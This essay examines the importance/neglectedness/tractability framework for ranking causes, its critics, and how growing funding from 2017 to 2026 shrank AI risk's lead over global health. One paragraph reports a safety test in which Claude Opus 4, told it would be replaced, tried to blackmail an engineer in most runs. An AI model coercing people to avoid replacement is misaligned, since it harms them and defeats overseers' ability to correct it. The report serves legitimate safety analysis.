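Neglect can be a bad sign even when returns diminish, because other people may have stayed away for good reason. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* considers an extreme case in which all donors share the same values and know the same facts. The last dollar would then achieve the same in every cause they funded. The unfunded causes would be the ones not worth funding, so a new donor who looked for neglected causes would end up with the worst options.

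Real donors are less rational than this, but they may still know something a newcomer doesn't. Suppose two causes look equally important and tractable to a newcomer, and one receives $10 million a year while the other receives $1 million. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar seems to do ten times as much good in the smaller cause. If the larger cause has more money because other donors correctly judged it ten times more promising, that advantage disappears. If their knowledge explains half of the gap on a logarithmic scale, an extra dollar does only about three times as much good in the smaller cause.

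80,000 Hours replies that society is far from efficient at doing good, though it counts neglect as a good sign only when the reasons for it are bad. Its career guide describes several bad reasons. One is that people respond to individuals they can see. 80,000 Hours reports that the public donated over $700,000 when a girl known as Baby Jessica fell into a well in Texas in 1987, while malaria, which killed more than 400,000 young children in 2021, attracts little comment. People also avoid causes that might make them look odd, and they wait until after an earthquake to buy earthquake insurance. Future generations are an especially clear case of neglect for bad reasons, since they can't vote, protest or pay anyone to protect them.

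Experts can also be slow to notice a real problem. *Slow reception and under-citedness in climate change research* shows that other scientists took a long time to cite Charles David Keeling's early papers and several other important papers on the climate. Between 1991 and 2010, the number of papers on climate change grew tenfold. The example proves that a neglected problem can be real, but we can't infer from it how often neglected problems turn out to be real, because people remember Keeling, whom later evidence supported, and have forgotten most of the warnings that turned out to be wrong.

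A donor should therefore look for causes that others neglect for reasons unrelated to how much good work on them could do. The simplest such reason is a difference in values, as in Todd's rule of thumb about causes that most people undervalue. finm prefers this version of neglectedness, which comes from Paul Christiano, because increasing returns are less of a problem for it. When the disagreement is about facts, finm suggests asking what bets one would make against the rest of the world.

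AI risk involved both kinds of disagreement. Longtermists cared more than most people about future generations, which could explain some of the neglect. But a catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill today's voters and company directors, so they had a strong reason to prevent it. Each country's incentive to leave the work to others explains part of their inaction. The rest must have come from people believing that the danger was small, distant or impossible to reduce, or never having thought about it. Anyone who saw the neglect of AI risk as an opportunity was therefore betting that these people were wrong or hadn't considered the problem.

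There was decent evidence that AI researchers hadn't looked into the risks, since neither Russell nor Karnofsky had found much serious discussion of them in the field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has since treated loss of control as a risk worth studying. That makes it less likely that researchers neglected the problem early on because they had good reason to think it wasn't real, though it doesn't show that the problem was solvable.

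80,000 Hours' last reply is that exploring a neglected problem has value even if the problem may be hopeless. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI safety research achieves nothing and a 10% chance that each doubling of effort removes 10% of the risk. On average, a doubling then removes 1% of the risk, the same as 80,000 Hours' estimate. If researchers learned within a few years which was true, funders could expand the field or leave it, and the early work would be worth more than its direct effect on the risk. The same is true of any neglected problem whose difficulty nobody has tested. The argument is weaker for AI safety than for a vaccine, because a vaccine trial gives a clear answer, whereas researchers may work for years on controlling future AI systems without learning whether their methods would succeed.

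## Should causes be ranked by these three factors at all?

The three factors are a sensible way to choose which causes to study first, but a weak basis for committing large sums of money. Even people who use the framework warn that the factors overlap and that donors must eventually choose between projects. Some philosophers object more fundamentally to asking what one more person or dollar can do, because many of the largest changes happen only when a lot of people act together.

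### Counting neglectedness more than once

*The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* (Wiblin, 2016) points out that people who score causes informally often count the same fact several times, so most of the case for a cause can come from a single observation. If hardly anyone works on a cause, it scores well on neglectedness. It may also score well on importance, because the problem stays serious while nobody is solving it, and on tractability, because nobody has tried the most promising approaches.

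Suppose two causes would be equally serious and equally easy if nobody worked on either. One is crowded and scores 3 out of 5 on every factor, for a product of 27. The other is neglected, so it should score 5 for neglectedness and 3 on the other two factors, for a product of 45. If raters also raise those two scores to 5 because its budget is small, the product becomes 125. The neglected cause then scores 4.6 times as high as the crowded one instead of 1.7 times, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

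Wiblin's remedy was to rate each factor while controlling for the others. For every cause on the list, users would have to ask how important it would be if nobody were doing anything about it, and how tractable it is compared with equally neglected causes.

The formal definitions prevent most double counting, but the estimates can still introduce it. Wiblin's own later profile of AI risk may contain an example. He expected progress partly because so few people had studied the problem that the easiest discoveries were probably still available. But a small field already gets a higher neglectedness score because doubling it takes fewer resources. With logarithmic returns, every doubling solves the same share of the problem, so the easy discoveries justify a higher solvability score only if early doublings solve more than later ones. The error, if it is one, is probably small. If this reason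 added one point to the solvability score, removing it would lower AI risk's total from 27 to 26.

Wiblin also warned that people often measure the wrong thing when they judge importance. His example was GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people. While it was developing and testing this approach, the relevant figure was the one to two billion people who might eventually benefit from the idea. Once most people in the aid world knew the arguments for cash, further donations mainly helped the people who received them, so it made more sense to ask how poor those people were. He expected any framework to struggle to compare inventing something new with expanding something that already exists. Comparing AI safety research with bednets raises this problem.

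He still wanted to keep the framework. It led to faster progress than building a persuasive cost-effectiveness estimate from scarce information, and he thought looking at a cause from several angles made a major error in one part of the research less damaging. This second advantage is weaker than it seems. If all three scores reflect the same small budget, they aren't independent reasons, and when users multiply the factors, a hundredfold error in one makes the result wrong by the same factor.

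### Does neglectedness need its own score?

John Halstead worked on a rival version of the framework at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. He argues that neglectedness shouldn't be a separate factor. Informally, tractability often means how much of a problem a given sum of money would solve. On that definition, multiplying tractability by importance gives the good the money would do, so there is no need to find out what anyone else is spending.

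The formal definition avoids this by measuring progress per percentage increase in resources. But Halstead thinks that anyone who can fill in all three numbers must already have a view about what another million dollars would achieve, and the framework was meant for people who had no such view. He also thinks the three separate scores make it easy to forget that 80,000 Hours' rankings imply definite claims about the cost-effectiveness of work on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change.

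In the Founders Pledge version, tractability is the share of a problem that an extra dollar would solve, and neglectedness is one of several things that affect it. Users compare causes in three steps:

1. They compare the importance of each problem with the resources it already gets, and put large problems with small budgets at the top.
2. They consider what else affects progress, such as political opposition, economic incentives and how much coordination a solution needs. To keep neglectedness out of this step, they imagine that all the problems receive equal resources.
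3. They decide whether these differences are big enough to change the order.

Halstead gives the example of nuclear power, which is much more neglected than renewable energy as a response to climate change, but arguably more unpopular at any level of spending. Users have to weigh neglectedness against unpopularity by judgement rather than by adding up scores, and they will often remain unsure which cause is better. Halstead thinks this uncertainty accurately reflects how little people know at this stage.

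Halstead's version wouldn't necessarily have hurt AI risk. On the 2017 figures, AI risk scored two points higher than global health on scale and nine points higher on neglectedness, so it would have been about 300,000 times ahead after the first step. To rank health higher, a sceptic would have had to argue that health work was more than 300,000 times as tractable at equal levels of neglect, whereas 80,000 Hours' solvability scores differed by a factor of only 100. But Halstead's version would at least have allowed that argument, because it has no minimum score for tractability.

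Readers of Halstead's article found problems with his alternative too. One pointed out that a problem with no funding gets an infinite score in the first step. Someone could define helping a single poor person who receives no aid as a cause and rank it first, even though helping anyone else in the same position would do as much good. Halstead replied that this was an extreme case and that people can still usefully compare sensible categories, such as malaria and diabetes.

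Another reader thought it would be hard to judge tractability while pretending not to know how neglected a problem is, and suggested scoring only importance and tractability. Neglectedness would then affect the tractability score as much as the evidence of diminishing returns justifies. This seems a better way to carry out Halstead's idea, because it doesn't start by giving neglectedness a large influence and then rely on people to correct for it.

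### When is a direct estimate better?

Where possible, Halstead would skip the three factors and estimate directly how much good an extra dollar does. For example, Giving What We Can compared health spending in Britain and in poor countries. Britain's National Health Service was willing to pay up to £20,000, or about $25,000, for a year of healthy life. GiveWell estimated at the time that bednets saved a child's life for about $7,500. The same amount would have bought roughly four months of healthy life at the British price. This comparison shows that bednets are the better purchase without any estimate of how crowded either field is.

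A second example is less convincing. The economist Lant Pritchett compared an anti-poverty programme that produced $1.72 in benefits for every dollar spent with research and advocacy for economic growth. He estimated that employing all the world's economists for 50 years would have cost about $300 billion, while China's change of economic strategy brought $14 trillion in extra output. If the economists raised the chance of that change by only four percentage points, their work was worth $560 billion, or about $1.87 for every dollar spent.

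Halstead notes that Pritchett never had to ask whether economics was neglected. But Pritchett's figure is the average return on the work of some 40,000 economists, and a donor needs to know what one more would add. If most of the credit belongs to a few early ideas, another economist could add almost nothing. The number of economists already at work is therefore relevant.

Direct estimates are also hard to make for AI safety. One commenter defended the formal framework by saying it would be very difficult to estimate how much good $1,000 would do in that field, or to tell whether someone else's estimate was sensible. The commenter felt more confident about estimating how good it would be to solve the problem, how much of it a doubling of the field would solve, and how much money the field already had.

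Halstead replied that he didn't see how this was easier, since both methods require some idea of what it would cost to make AI safe. He is right that they contain the same information. If doubling a $10 million field removes 1% of the risk, then $1,000 removes about a ten-thousandth of 1%. But hardly anyone has useful intuitions about so small a number, whereas a researcher can at least imagine what the new people would do if the field doubled in size. Asking the questions separately makes a guess easier to discuss, but no better informed.

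Halstead accepts that the framework is useful when one cause beats another on all three factors, or when people know almost nothing else about the causes. He objects to using it for difficult, high-stakes decisions. A choice between global poverty and climate change, for example, could affect tens of millions of dollars, and before making it he would want to study how countries grow, how much damage carbon emissions do and which policies could pass. For AI risk, he thinks people need to discuss whether technical safety research could make progress. Open Philanthropy did roughly this in 2015 and 2016, when it read research proposals and interviewed researchers before making AI risk a priority.

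### Donors fund projects, not causes

Michael Dickens, an effective altruist who writes about where to donate, argued in 2016 that the framework applies to problems, while donors have to choose solutions. Someone who wants to reduce global poverty has to give to something specific, such as a charity that distributes deworming pills or a campaign for a particular law. A cause that looks unpromising overall may contain one excellent project that everyone has missed, and a promising cause may contain nothing worth funding.

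Dickens recommended estimating how much good a project had done, asking how strong the evidence was, and then considering whether new money would do as much as earlier money had. He used a rough version of this method when he donated to Raising for Effective Giving, a group that raised money for other charities, because its fundraising record gave him something to measure. He thought people should use the three factors only for a rough overview of a cause, before looking seriously at the projects within it. 80,000 Hours had told its readers to be very skeptical of the scores, and Dickens replied that there is no point in making a ranking if its scores call for too much skepticism.

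His method works much better for a charity with a track record than for a new field. In 2016, no AI safety group could show that it had prevented a catastrophe, so a donor who insisted on past results would have had little evidence to judge by.

People do sometimes choose causes. A graduate who trains in machine learning has largely chosen a field before knowing which projects will need help in ten years. A large funder makes a similar commitment when it hires specialists, as Open Philanthropy usually does once it starts funding a cause.

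A doctoral thesis chapter posted in response to Halstead's article takes Dickens's point further. People can rule out a whole cause without looking at projects if every possible solution would fail, for instance because the problem is tiny or others will solve it anyway. But to judge how tractable any other cause is, they must have some solution in mind, even if they never write it down. So when they say that one cause is more pressing than another, they are really comparing the best solutions they know of.

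People who rank causes by these factors may reject one because they haven't thought of a good solution, and then never look at it again. Early sceptics of AI risk could have dismissed it too quickly for this reason, and its supporters could have made the same mistake about other causes. A low tractability score is a poor reason to stop considering a cause unless someone has searched hard for good projects.

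### Is it a mistake to think at the margin?

In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), a review of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan objected to marginal thinking itself. She pointed out that people who calculate what one more person can achieve assume that everybody else will carry on as before. They treat political and economic institutions as fixed and look for small improvements within them. MacAskill had estimated that a particular Oxford student's attempt to enter Parliament was worth £8 million in expectation, partly because about one in thirty politically ambitious students on her course had become MPs. Srinivasan doubted that anyone could do the same calculation for an anti-capitalist revolutionary, who wants a world too different from ours to put a number on.

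She also worried that people could use such calculations to reach conclusions they already liked, and AI risk was her main example. Several technology entrepreneurs were funding work on the problem, and she thought they had an obvious reason to like the idea that their own industry would decide humanity's fate. Their motives don't show that the entrepreneurs were wrong, but they are a reason for caution when so much depends on judgements about tractability that nobody can test. *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, an effective altruist's post on the EA Forum, described the essay as some of the most thoughtful outside criticism in some time.

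Defenders reply that individuals must think as individuals. *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* (Broi, 2019) quotes the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who wrote "I am neither a community nor a state" and said he could determine only what he himself would do. Another philosopher, Brian Berkey, argues that if one person's help would make a major reform more likely, effective altruists can already recommend it. If that help would achieve nothing because too few others will join, he argues, it seems unreasonable to ask for it when the person could help someone else instead.

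Gabriel, in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* (2017), suggests why effective altruists might still be bad at reform. He cites estimates that trade barriers cost people in the poorest countries around $100 billion a year and illicit financial flows another $25 billion. A campaign with a small chance of changing this could be worth more than most aid. But he points out that the abolitionists and the civil rights movement were committed to one goal. Their members built up expertise, won supporters who admired their integrity, kept going when the odds were against them, and noticed opportunities that others would have missed. People who move on whenever a cause becomes less neglected may give up too soon.

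Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017) reply in *Effective altruism: an elucidation and a defence* that Gabriel describes the movement too narrowly, because it covers far more than health programmes with evidence from randomised trials. That is a good answer to the charge that effective altruists ignore politics, but it doesn't show that they would stick with a long campaign. 80,000 Hours' allowance for personal fit addresses that concern better. An experienced campaigner may be ten times as useful in a familiar field as in a new one, and so has good reason to stay even after others have joined. Neglectedness is a better guide for people who haven't yet chosen a field.

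### Can everyone do their best and the group still fail?

Dietz (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, describes a case in which each person does the most good they can but the group does far less than it could. Two donors must each choose between giving cash to poor people and funding a campaign to remove restrictions on immigration. The campaign will succeed only if both of them support it:

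| | The other donor gives cash | The other donor funds the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| **You give cash** | Two people escape poverty | One person escapes poverty |
| **You fund the campaign** | One person escapes poverty | Millions escape poverty |

If both give cash, neither can do better by switching alone, but together they miss the chance to help millions. Dietz thinks the advice to look for neglected causes makes this kind of failure more likely, because campaigns to change institutions often attract a lot of attention.

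He argues that effective altruists also have an obligation as a group, and that they could meet it through what economists call team reasoning. Each person works out which plan would be best for the group and then does their part, provided they expect the others to do theirs. He doesn't say that a donor should fund a hopeless campaign alone. Collins (2019) similarly argues in *Beyond individualism* that people have a duty to signal that they are willing to coordinate. Such signals would solve the problem in Dietz's case, because each donor would fund the campaign if they knew the other would.

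Broi replies that real donors can talk to each other. Even someone who cares only about their own impact has a reason to do so, since arranging a joint campaign may be the most useful thing they can do. He also doubts that real campaigns resemble the table. Dietz suggests that members of Giving What We Can might have used the $25 million they had donated to oppose Donald Trump in 2016, but Hillary Clinton's campaign outspent Trump's by about $370 million and still lost. Nobody knew how much money would have been enough, so each donor could expect to have a small but nonzero effect on the chance of winning.

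Broi thinks the objection is stronger against effective altruists' methods than against their principles. Because effective altruists expect diminishing returns, they tend to take the easiest opportunities first and spend money as it arrives. If a large reform has increasing returns, they might do better to save up and agree on a joint plan. A donor who considers only what their own budget can fund will miss such a plan. The easy improvements could also make the larger reform more expensive.

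This criticism is sound, but it doesn't mean that political causes deserve priority. Broi admits that it is hard to find uncontroversial examples of reforms with increasing returns. Anyone who proposes such a reform has to estimate how many people it needs and whether they would join, and these estimates may be as uncertain as any tractability score.

### Large groups should spread their effort

MacAskill told a conference in San Francisco in 2017 that, as the effective altruism community grew, it had become more important to ask how *we* can do the most good, and not only how *I* can. This suggests a reply to many objections about marginal thinking. A large group can treat its money and people as a portfolio, dividing them among causes and judging the combined result. The three factors would then help it decide how much to give each cause, and it wouldn't have to put everything into the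 top-ranked one.

The size of the group matters because its own spending makes a cause less neglected. Suppose a small cause receives $10 million a year and a large one receives $100 million. Both have logarithmic returns, and importance times tractability is twice as high for the large cause. An extra dollar does five times as much good in the small cause, so a donor with $1 million should give it all there.

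A funder with $190 million should instead split its money between the two causes. The first $40 million should go to the small cause, bringing that cause's total to $50 million. A dollar then does equal good in either cause, and the funder should give the large cause $2 for every further $1 it gives the small one. In total, it gives $90 million to the small cause and $100 million to the large one. The large cause gets more than half the money despite ranking lower, and the funder does about 23% more good than it would by giving everything to the small cause.

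The same reasoning applies to people, who are less interchangeable than dollars. A field may have enough mathematicians but nobody who understands government. A lawyer can be more useful there than you would expect from the field's average tractability, even if another cause has a higher total score. Gabriel also favours a division of labour, noting that effective altruists already have separate organisations for poverty, animal welfare and existential risk. He would like them to work with campaigners committed to a single cause.

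Small donors can't ignore the rest of the portfolio either. Gabriel points out that if an individual stopped giving to one of GiveWell's top charities, a large foundation would probably fill the gap. The individual's donation may therefore mainly free up money for the foundation. If so, the donation's effect depends on how the foundation uses that money, and the charity's results are a poor measure of the donor's impact.

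Dividing effort doesn't solve Dietz's problem by itself. If the group sends each dollar wherever that dollar currently does the most good, it will never start a campaign that needs everyone's money. To find such campaigns, it has to compare whole plans. Its members also have to agree on roughly what counts as good, and someone has to keep track of what the others are doing. Berkey replied to Dietz that effective altruism is already a social movement, so it is less individualistic than critics suggest. But a social movement doesn't necessarily have an agreed plan.

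### How Open Philanthropy's method answers the critics

Emily Oehlsen's 2024 paper describes the method Open Philanthropy uses in its work on global health and wellbeing, which already includes much of what the critics wanted. Where the staff can estimate benefits directly, they convert them into a common unit, the value of giving $1 to someone with an income of $50,000. A year of healthy life counts as $100,000, and a 1% rise in income counts equally for rich and poor. In 2021, the staff set their minimum standard at benefits of $1,000 for every dollar spent, which means paying no more than $100 for a year of healthy life. If a grant falls below the current standard, they save the money for something better.

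They keep the three factors mainly for unfamiliar causes, which is close to the role Halstead gave the framework. Like him, they compare the size of a problem with its funding. Philanthropists spent about 45 cents on lead exposure for every year of healthy life lost to it, at most a thousandth of the figure for cancer. Oehlsen acknowledges that this comparison doesn't show how tractable a problem is.

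The staff therefore looked for projects that had worked, as Dickens would have advised. One was an effort to stop lead contamination of turmeric in Bangladesh, which cut the share of contaminated samples from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021.

Oehlsen writes that tractability is typically the hardest factor to assess and that many causes fall into "a vague, middling range". Neglectedness therefore has a large influence on the ranking, as it does with 80,000 Hours' solvability scores, at least until someone has studied the projects closely.

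Open Philanthropy also divides its money among moral views that have no common unit. Its staff think they should make a grant if it would do an outstanding amount of good according to one plausible view while giving up only a modest amount according to another. Oehlsen's example is farm animals. American shelters and rescue groups raise about $431 for each animal they take in, while groups that help farm animals raise about one cent for each animal farmed. A funder can act on this difference without settling how a chicken's suffering compares with a death from tuberculosis.

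She partly concedes Srinivasan's objection. Open Philanthropy has funded campaigns for easier immigration and fewer restrictions on building homes, so it doesn't treat institutions as fixed. But she admits that its methods may lead it to overrate small changes and underrate the possibility of transformation, and that it struggles to measure effects indirect or far in the future.

Those limits matter a lot for AI risk, which Open Philanthropy handled in a separate portfolio that Oehlsen's paper doesn't cover. In health, the staff can check a judgement based on the three factors against deaths, incomes and blood samples, but funders of AI safety research have no comparable check.

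## What happens to the case for AI risk as more people work on it?

AI risk is far less neglected than it was when 80,000 Hours first put it at the top of its list. The world spent about $10 million on it in 2017, and philanthropists alone expect to commit well over $1 billion in 2026. Under the old rubric, that growth removes most of AI risk's lead over global health. People who still rank it first reply that the danger is closer than it seemed, that companies spend far more on making AI powerful than on making it safe, and that hardly anyone works on some parts of the problem.

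### Money and staff from 2020 to 2026

80,000 Hours put spending on AI risk at around $50 million in 2020 and later used a figure of about $100 million a year. Its current ranking, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, gives an upper estimate of $1 billion. That covers grants and government funding but leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. 80,000 Hours also estimates that about 1,000 people do research on alignment and control. (Control means safeguards that limit the damage if an AI system turns out to have the wrong goals.)

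The staff estimate comes from a 2025 count of people at about 100 organisations. It found roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy, compared with 400 altogether in 2022. The count includes about 40 technical researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, as well as about 75 people at Britain's AI Security Institute and 50 at the European AI Office. Many of these numbers are rough. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the count listed 10 people there when there were about 18, and that many academics work on AI safety without belonging to an organisation that uses the name. *Safety Research & Resources* attributes to 80,000 Hours a wider estimate of "several thousand people", including researchers at major AI companies and universities.

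The most detailed figures for philanthropy come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, an online platform for funding projects, lists 13 funders, whose grants add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of each total. The totals leave out company safety teams and government institutes' budgets, and they include some money twice because funders give through one another. Some of the 2026 figures are only plans. For example, Manifund expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, but by November the foundation had not published a list of these grants.

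Grantees will spend some of this money over several years. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Farquhar counted money in the year researchers spent it, so his figures for 2014 to 2017 are not strictly comparable with these commitments. If every grant on Manifund's list lasted two years, spending in 2026 would be about $1.2 billion instead of $1.85 billion. The difference between commitments and spending may also explain why *Field Building Analysis* puts all philanthropic funding for 2024 at $110–130 million, less than Coefficient Giving alone committed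 that year.

### What would AI risk score today?

Each tenfold rise in resources costs two points for neglectedness. This table keeps the 2017 scores of 15 for scale and 4 for solvability and changes only the resources:

| Estimate | Resources per year | Neglectedness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2017 | $10 million | 8 | 27 |
| 80,000 Hours, 2020 | $50 million | 6.6 | 25.6 |
| 80,000 Hours, later figure | $100 million | 6 | 25 |
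| Manifund's funders, 2025 | $570 million | 4.5 | 23.5 |
| 80,000 Hours, current upper estimate | $1 billion | 4 | 23 |
| Manifund's funders, 2026 | $1.85 billion | 3.5 | 22.5 |
| 80,000 Hours, current staff estimate | 1,000 people | 6 | 25 |

On the 2026 funding figure, an extra dollar spent on AI risk does about 1/185 as much good as it did in 2017. Global health scored about 20, so AI risk's lead has shrunk from seven points to two and a half. 80,000 Hours would regard that as close. The best health programmes score at least 22, roughly level with AI risk. Factory farming now receives about $400 million a year, less than a quarter of what funders expect to commit to AI safety, and would score about 19–21.

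Neglectedness scores based on money and on staff are very different. The rubric counts one full-time worker as $100,000 a year, but funders expect to commit over $1.5 million in 2026 for each person in the 2025 count. Some of this will pay for computing, higher salaries and work in later years. 80,000 Hours' rule is to use the lower score, which here is the one based on money. But Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, so the higher score may be a better guide for a suitable researcher.

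A higher estimate of the danger can restore only part of the loss. The scale score of 15 corresponds to about a 3% chance of catastrophe. A later estimate from 80,000 Hours, of about 10%, adds one point. Even if catastrophe were certain, scale would rise by only three points, less than the four and a half lost to the growth in funding.

A higher solvability score would have to make up the rest. With a scale score of 16, AI risk would lead global health by four points, 80,000 Hours' threshold for reasonable confidence, if doubling today's effort removed about 2% of the risk. That is only twice the old estimate of 1%. But for AI risk to return to 27 points, a doubling would have to remove more than half of the risk.

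There is good reason to raise the solvability score somewhat. Researchers can now experiment on capable AI systems, which hardly existed in 2017. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 read emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 90% of cases. Tests like this at least let researchers check whether a safety method changes a system's behaviour. But 80,000 Hours also says that it is much harder to know whether you are making progress on AI risk than on global health or factory farming. Doubling the field also now means finding another 1,000 people, or another $1–2 billion a year, instead of 100 people and $10 million.

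### Does a closer danger make up for the extra money?

In 2020, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus put artificial general intelligence (AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as people can) 50 years away. 80,000 Hours reports that the median has since fallen to five years. Oehlsen, who now leads Coefficient Giving's grantmaking on AI safety, gives shorter timelines as a main reason to spend more and to spend it faster. She cites rapid technical progress, AI agents that write software, and the growth of AI companies' revenue.

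A closer deadline makes a problem more neglected because other people have less time to work on it. If funders keep spending $1.85 billion a year, they will spend $37 billion over 20 years but only about $9 billion over five. That fourfold difference is worth about 1.2 points. A closer deadline also makes early work less likely to prove redundant, a risk that used to worry Open Philanthropy.

But a short deadline rules out some useful work. A student who starts a five-year doctorate may finish too late to help, and a research programme that needs ten years is worth little if AI becomes dangerous in five. This lowers solvability, possibly by as much as the deadline raises neglectedness.

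Urgency is a stronger argument about when to give than about which cause to choose. Coefficient Giving points out that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they get today is worth more than money they get in two years. A donor who already supports both AI safety and malaria nets might therefore fund AI safety first. But children are also dying of malaria now, so a donor who has to pick one cause still needs to know how much good a dollar does in each.

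### Is safety spending too small beside AI development?

80,000 Hours calls the number of alignment and control researchers tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies invest each year in more powerful AI. The ratio of that investment to safety funding is still over 100 to one, as it was when Wiblin wrote his profile, even though safety funding has since grown more than a hundredfold. Anyone who judged neglectedness by this ratio would never consider AI safety crowded as long as AI investment grew as fast as safety funding.

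The gap in staff is much smaller than the gap in money. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 researchers work on the most advanced AI systems, so there is at least one alignment or control researcher for every ten of them. Much of the gap in money comes from AI companies' spending on chips and data centres.

Still, AI development affects the case for safety work because each new generation of systems may bring new dangers, so the problem can grow while people work on it. If the amount of safety work needed doubled every year, a field that doubled its budget each year would only keep up. This is a reason to revise the estimates of scale and solvability, but anyone who makes this argument has to explain what the extra work would be.

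### Are narrower AI problems really neglected?

In June 2025, 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list of pressing problems. A dictator today needs the loyalty of many soldiers, but if AI systems ran the army, one person could control it. A company or government could also train a widely used AI system to serve it in secret. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* suggests that working on power grabs might be more important than working on AI takeover, partly because so few people do it. 80,000 Hours now puts the number at only tens of people.

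Almost any problem looks neglected if defined narrowly enough, so it is fair to suspect that 80,000 Hours has simply redrawn the boundaries. But doing so doesn't automatically raise a score. Suppose 1,000 people work on a problem, and we divide it into ten equally important and equally tractable parts with 100 people each. Each part scores two points lower on scale and two points higher on neglectedness, so its total is the same as the whole problem's. A part scores higher than the whole only if it gets less than its fair share of the work.

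Power grabs probably pass this test. If 30 people work on them and 1,000 work on alignment and control, and both problems are equally tractable, an extra person does more good on power grabs as long as they make up more than about 3% of the combined importance. The boundary between the two problems is also natural. 80,000 Hours points out that solving alignment would not stop people from using an obedient AI system to seize power, and a more reliable system might even help them. By contrast, "loss of control of AI in hospitals" would look extremely neglected, but general alignment research would help to solve it.

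However, the figure of 30 people leaves out those who work on the problem indirectly, by defending courts and elections, enforcing competition law or campaigning for AI companies to be more open. And 80,000 Hours ranks power grabs and loss of control as nearly tied, although power grabs would score about three points higher on neglectedness. Unless it thinks power grabs are much less important or much harder to prevent, it can't be giving the staff numbers their full weight.

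People who work on the moral status of digital minds want to know whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, and how we should treat them if so. In 2024, 80,000 Hours counted only dozens of people working on this full-time, with a few small sources of funding. The problem may not stay neglected. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, now includes the welfare of AI systems among its main interests, according to Manifund. But someone who moves from alignment to digital minds is switching causes, so even if digital minds remain neglected, that doesn't make work on loss of control any less crowded.

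80,000 Hours compares these emerging problems to AI safety about a decade ago, when the field's pioneers had an unusually large impact, partly because nobody else was doing the work. The comparison is encouraging but selective, because we hear less about small fields that came to nothing. 80,000 Hours also warns that the new problems may be very hard or less pressing than they seem, that there are few jobs, and that early workers could do harm by steering a field in a bad direction.

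In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) recommends a similar move for the whole effective altruism movement, beyond traditional AI safety to neglected problems such as AI persuasion, the character of AI systems and the governance of space. As a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, he isn't an independent source of support for its new list. But his advice is consistent with the ITN framework, which should lead people away from a problem as more people work on it. The advice about what to work on next is sound, though it is a poor argument that AI safety as a whole is still neglected.

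### How do rankings use neglectedness now?

80,000 Hours still says that a problem's priority depends on the product of its scale, neglectedness and solvability. But it explained recent changes to its list of problems using both figures and judgement, without giving new total scores under its old rubric.

In October 2024, 80,000 Hours moved climate change out of its top group. It explained that climate change was much less neglected than its other priorities, and that annual climate finance had nearly doubled from $640 billion in 2019–20 to $1.265 trillion. A doubling lowers a problem's neglectedness score by only 0.6 points, far less than AI risk lost over the same years. The high level of climate funding and lower projections of warming mattered more than the growth in funding. Under existing policies, projected warming by 2100 fell from about 3.9°C in 2014 to about 2.7°C in 2024.

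Factory farming moved into the top group at the same time. 80,000 Hours cited low funding, about $410 million a year, and new research suggesting that farmed animals' capacity to suffer is hard to dismiss. It also gave more weight to doubts about whether anyone can predictably improve the distant future and whether that future will be good. It concluded that factory farming was roughly as pressing as smaller existential risks such as nuclear weapons, but less pressing than AI.

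The 2025 changes relied even less on scores. 80,000 Hours removed global priorities research and building effective altruism from the list because it found them hard to compare with the problems they were meant to help solve. Similar entries had topped its first published list in 2014. It also merged nuclear weapons into the broader problem of great power conflict. 80,000 Hours calls the result its "best current guess" and says the changes follow its new strategy of helping the transition to artificial general intelligence go well. That strategy is based on a judgment that AI is important, so the new list is not independent evidence for that judgment.

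80,000 Hours suggests that a person working on AI risk could plausibly have 100 times as much impact as one working on the best global health programmes. We can check this claim against the old rubric. If AI risk scores 16 for scale, 6 for neglectedness (based on staff) and 4 for solvability, its total is 26, which is four points more than the best health programmes, or a factor of 100. If we measure neglectedness by money instead of staff, the factor falls to ten or less. The claim is therefore plausible for someone choosing a career but looks too high for a donor.

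Coefficient Giving has been more open about relaxing its use of neglectedness. It still prefers causes that get little attention and finds that the first dollars in a neglected field can go especially far. But it says a cause doesn't need to be neglected, because a funder with expertise can find valuable gaps in a crowded one. It also reviews its programmes periodically, in case other funders have entered the field.

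Coefficient Giving now treats other donors' money as a reason to spend more on AI safety. Normally, a donor who expects others to fund the best projects should give elsewhere. Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new philanthropy and wants to build organisations that can use it well. This makes sense if the field is short of organisations and skilled people, which take time to develop. But it also makes neglectedness difficult to use as a limit on spending, because having few other donors and having many both become reasons to give.

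Coefficient Giving says it will keep growing its AI work as long as it finds projects worth backing, and will turn down even some good proposals. This is closer to judging the value of the next grant than to scoring the cause. The quality of those judgements matters a great deal, and the staff now make them faster. Twelve days after the first conversation, they approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety.

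### Should the next dollar go elsewhere?

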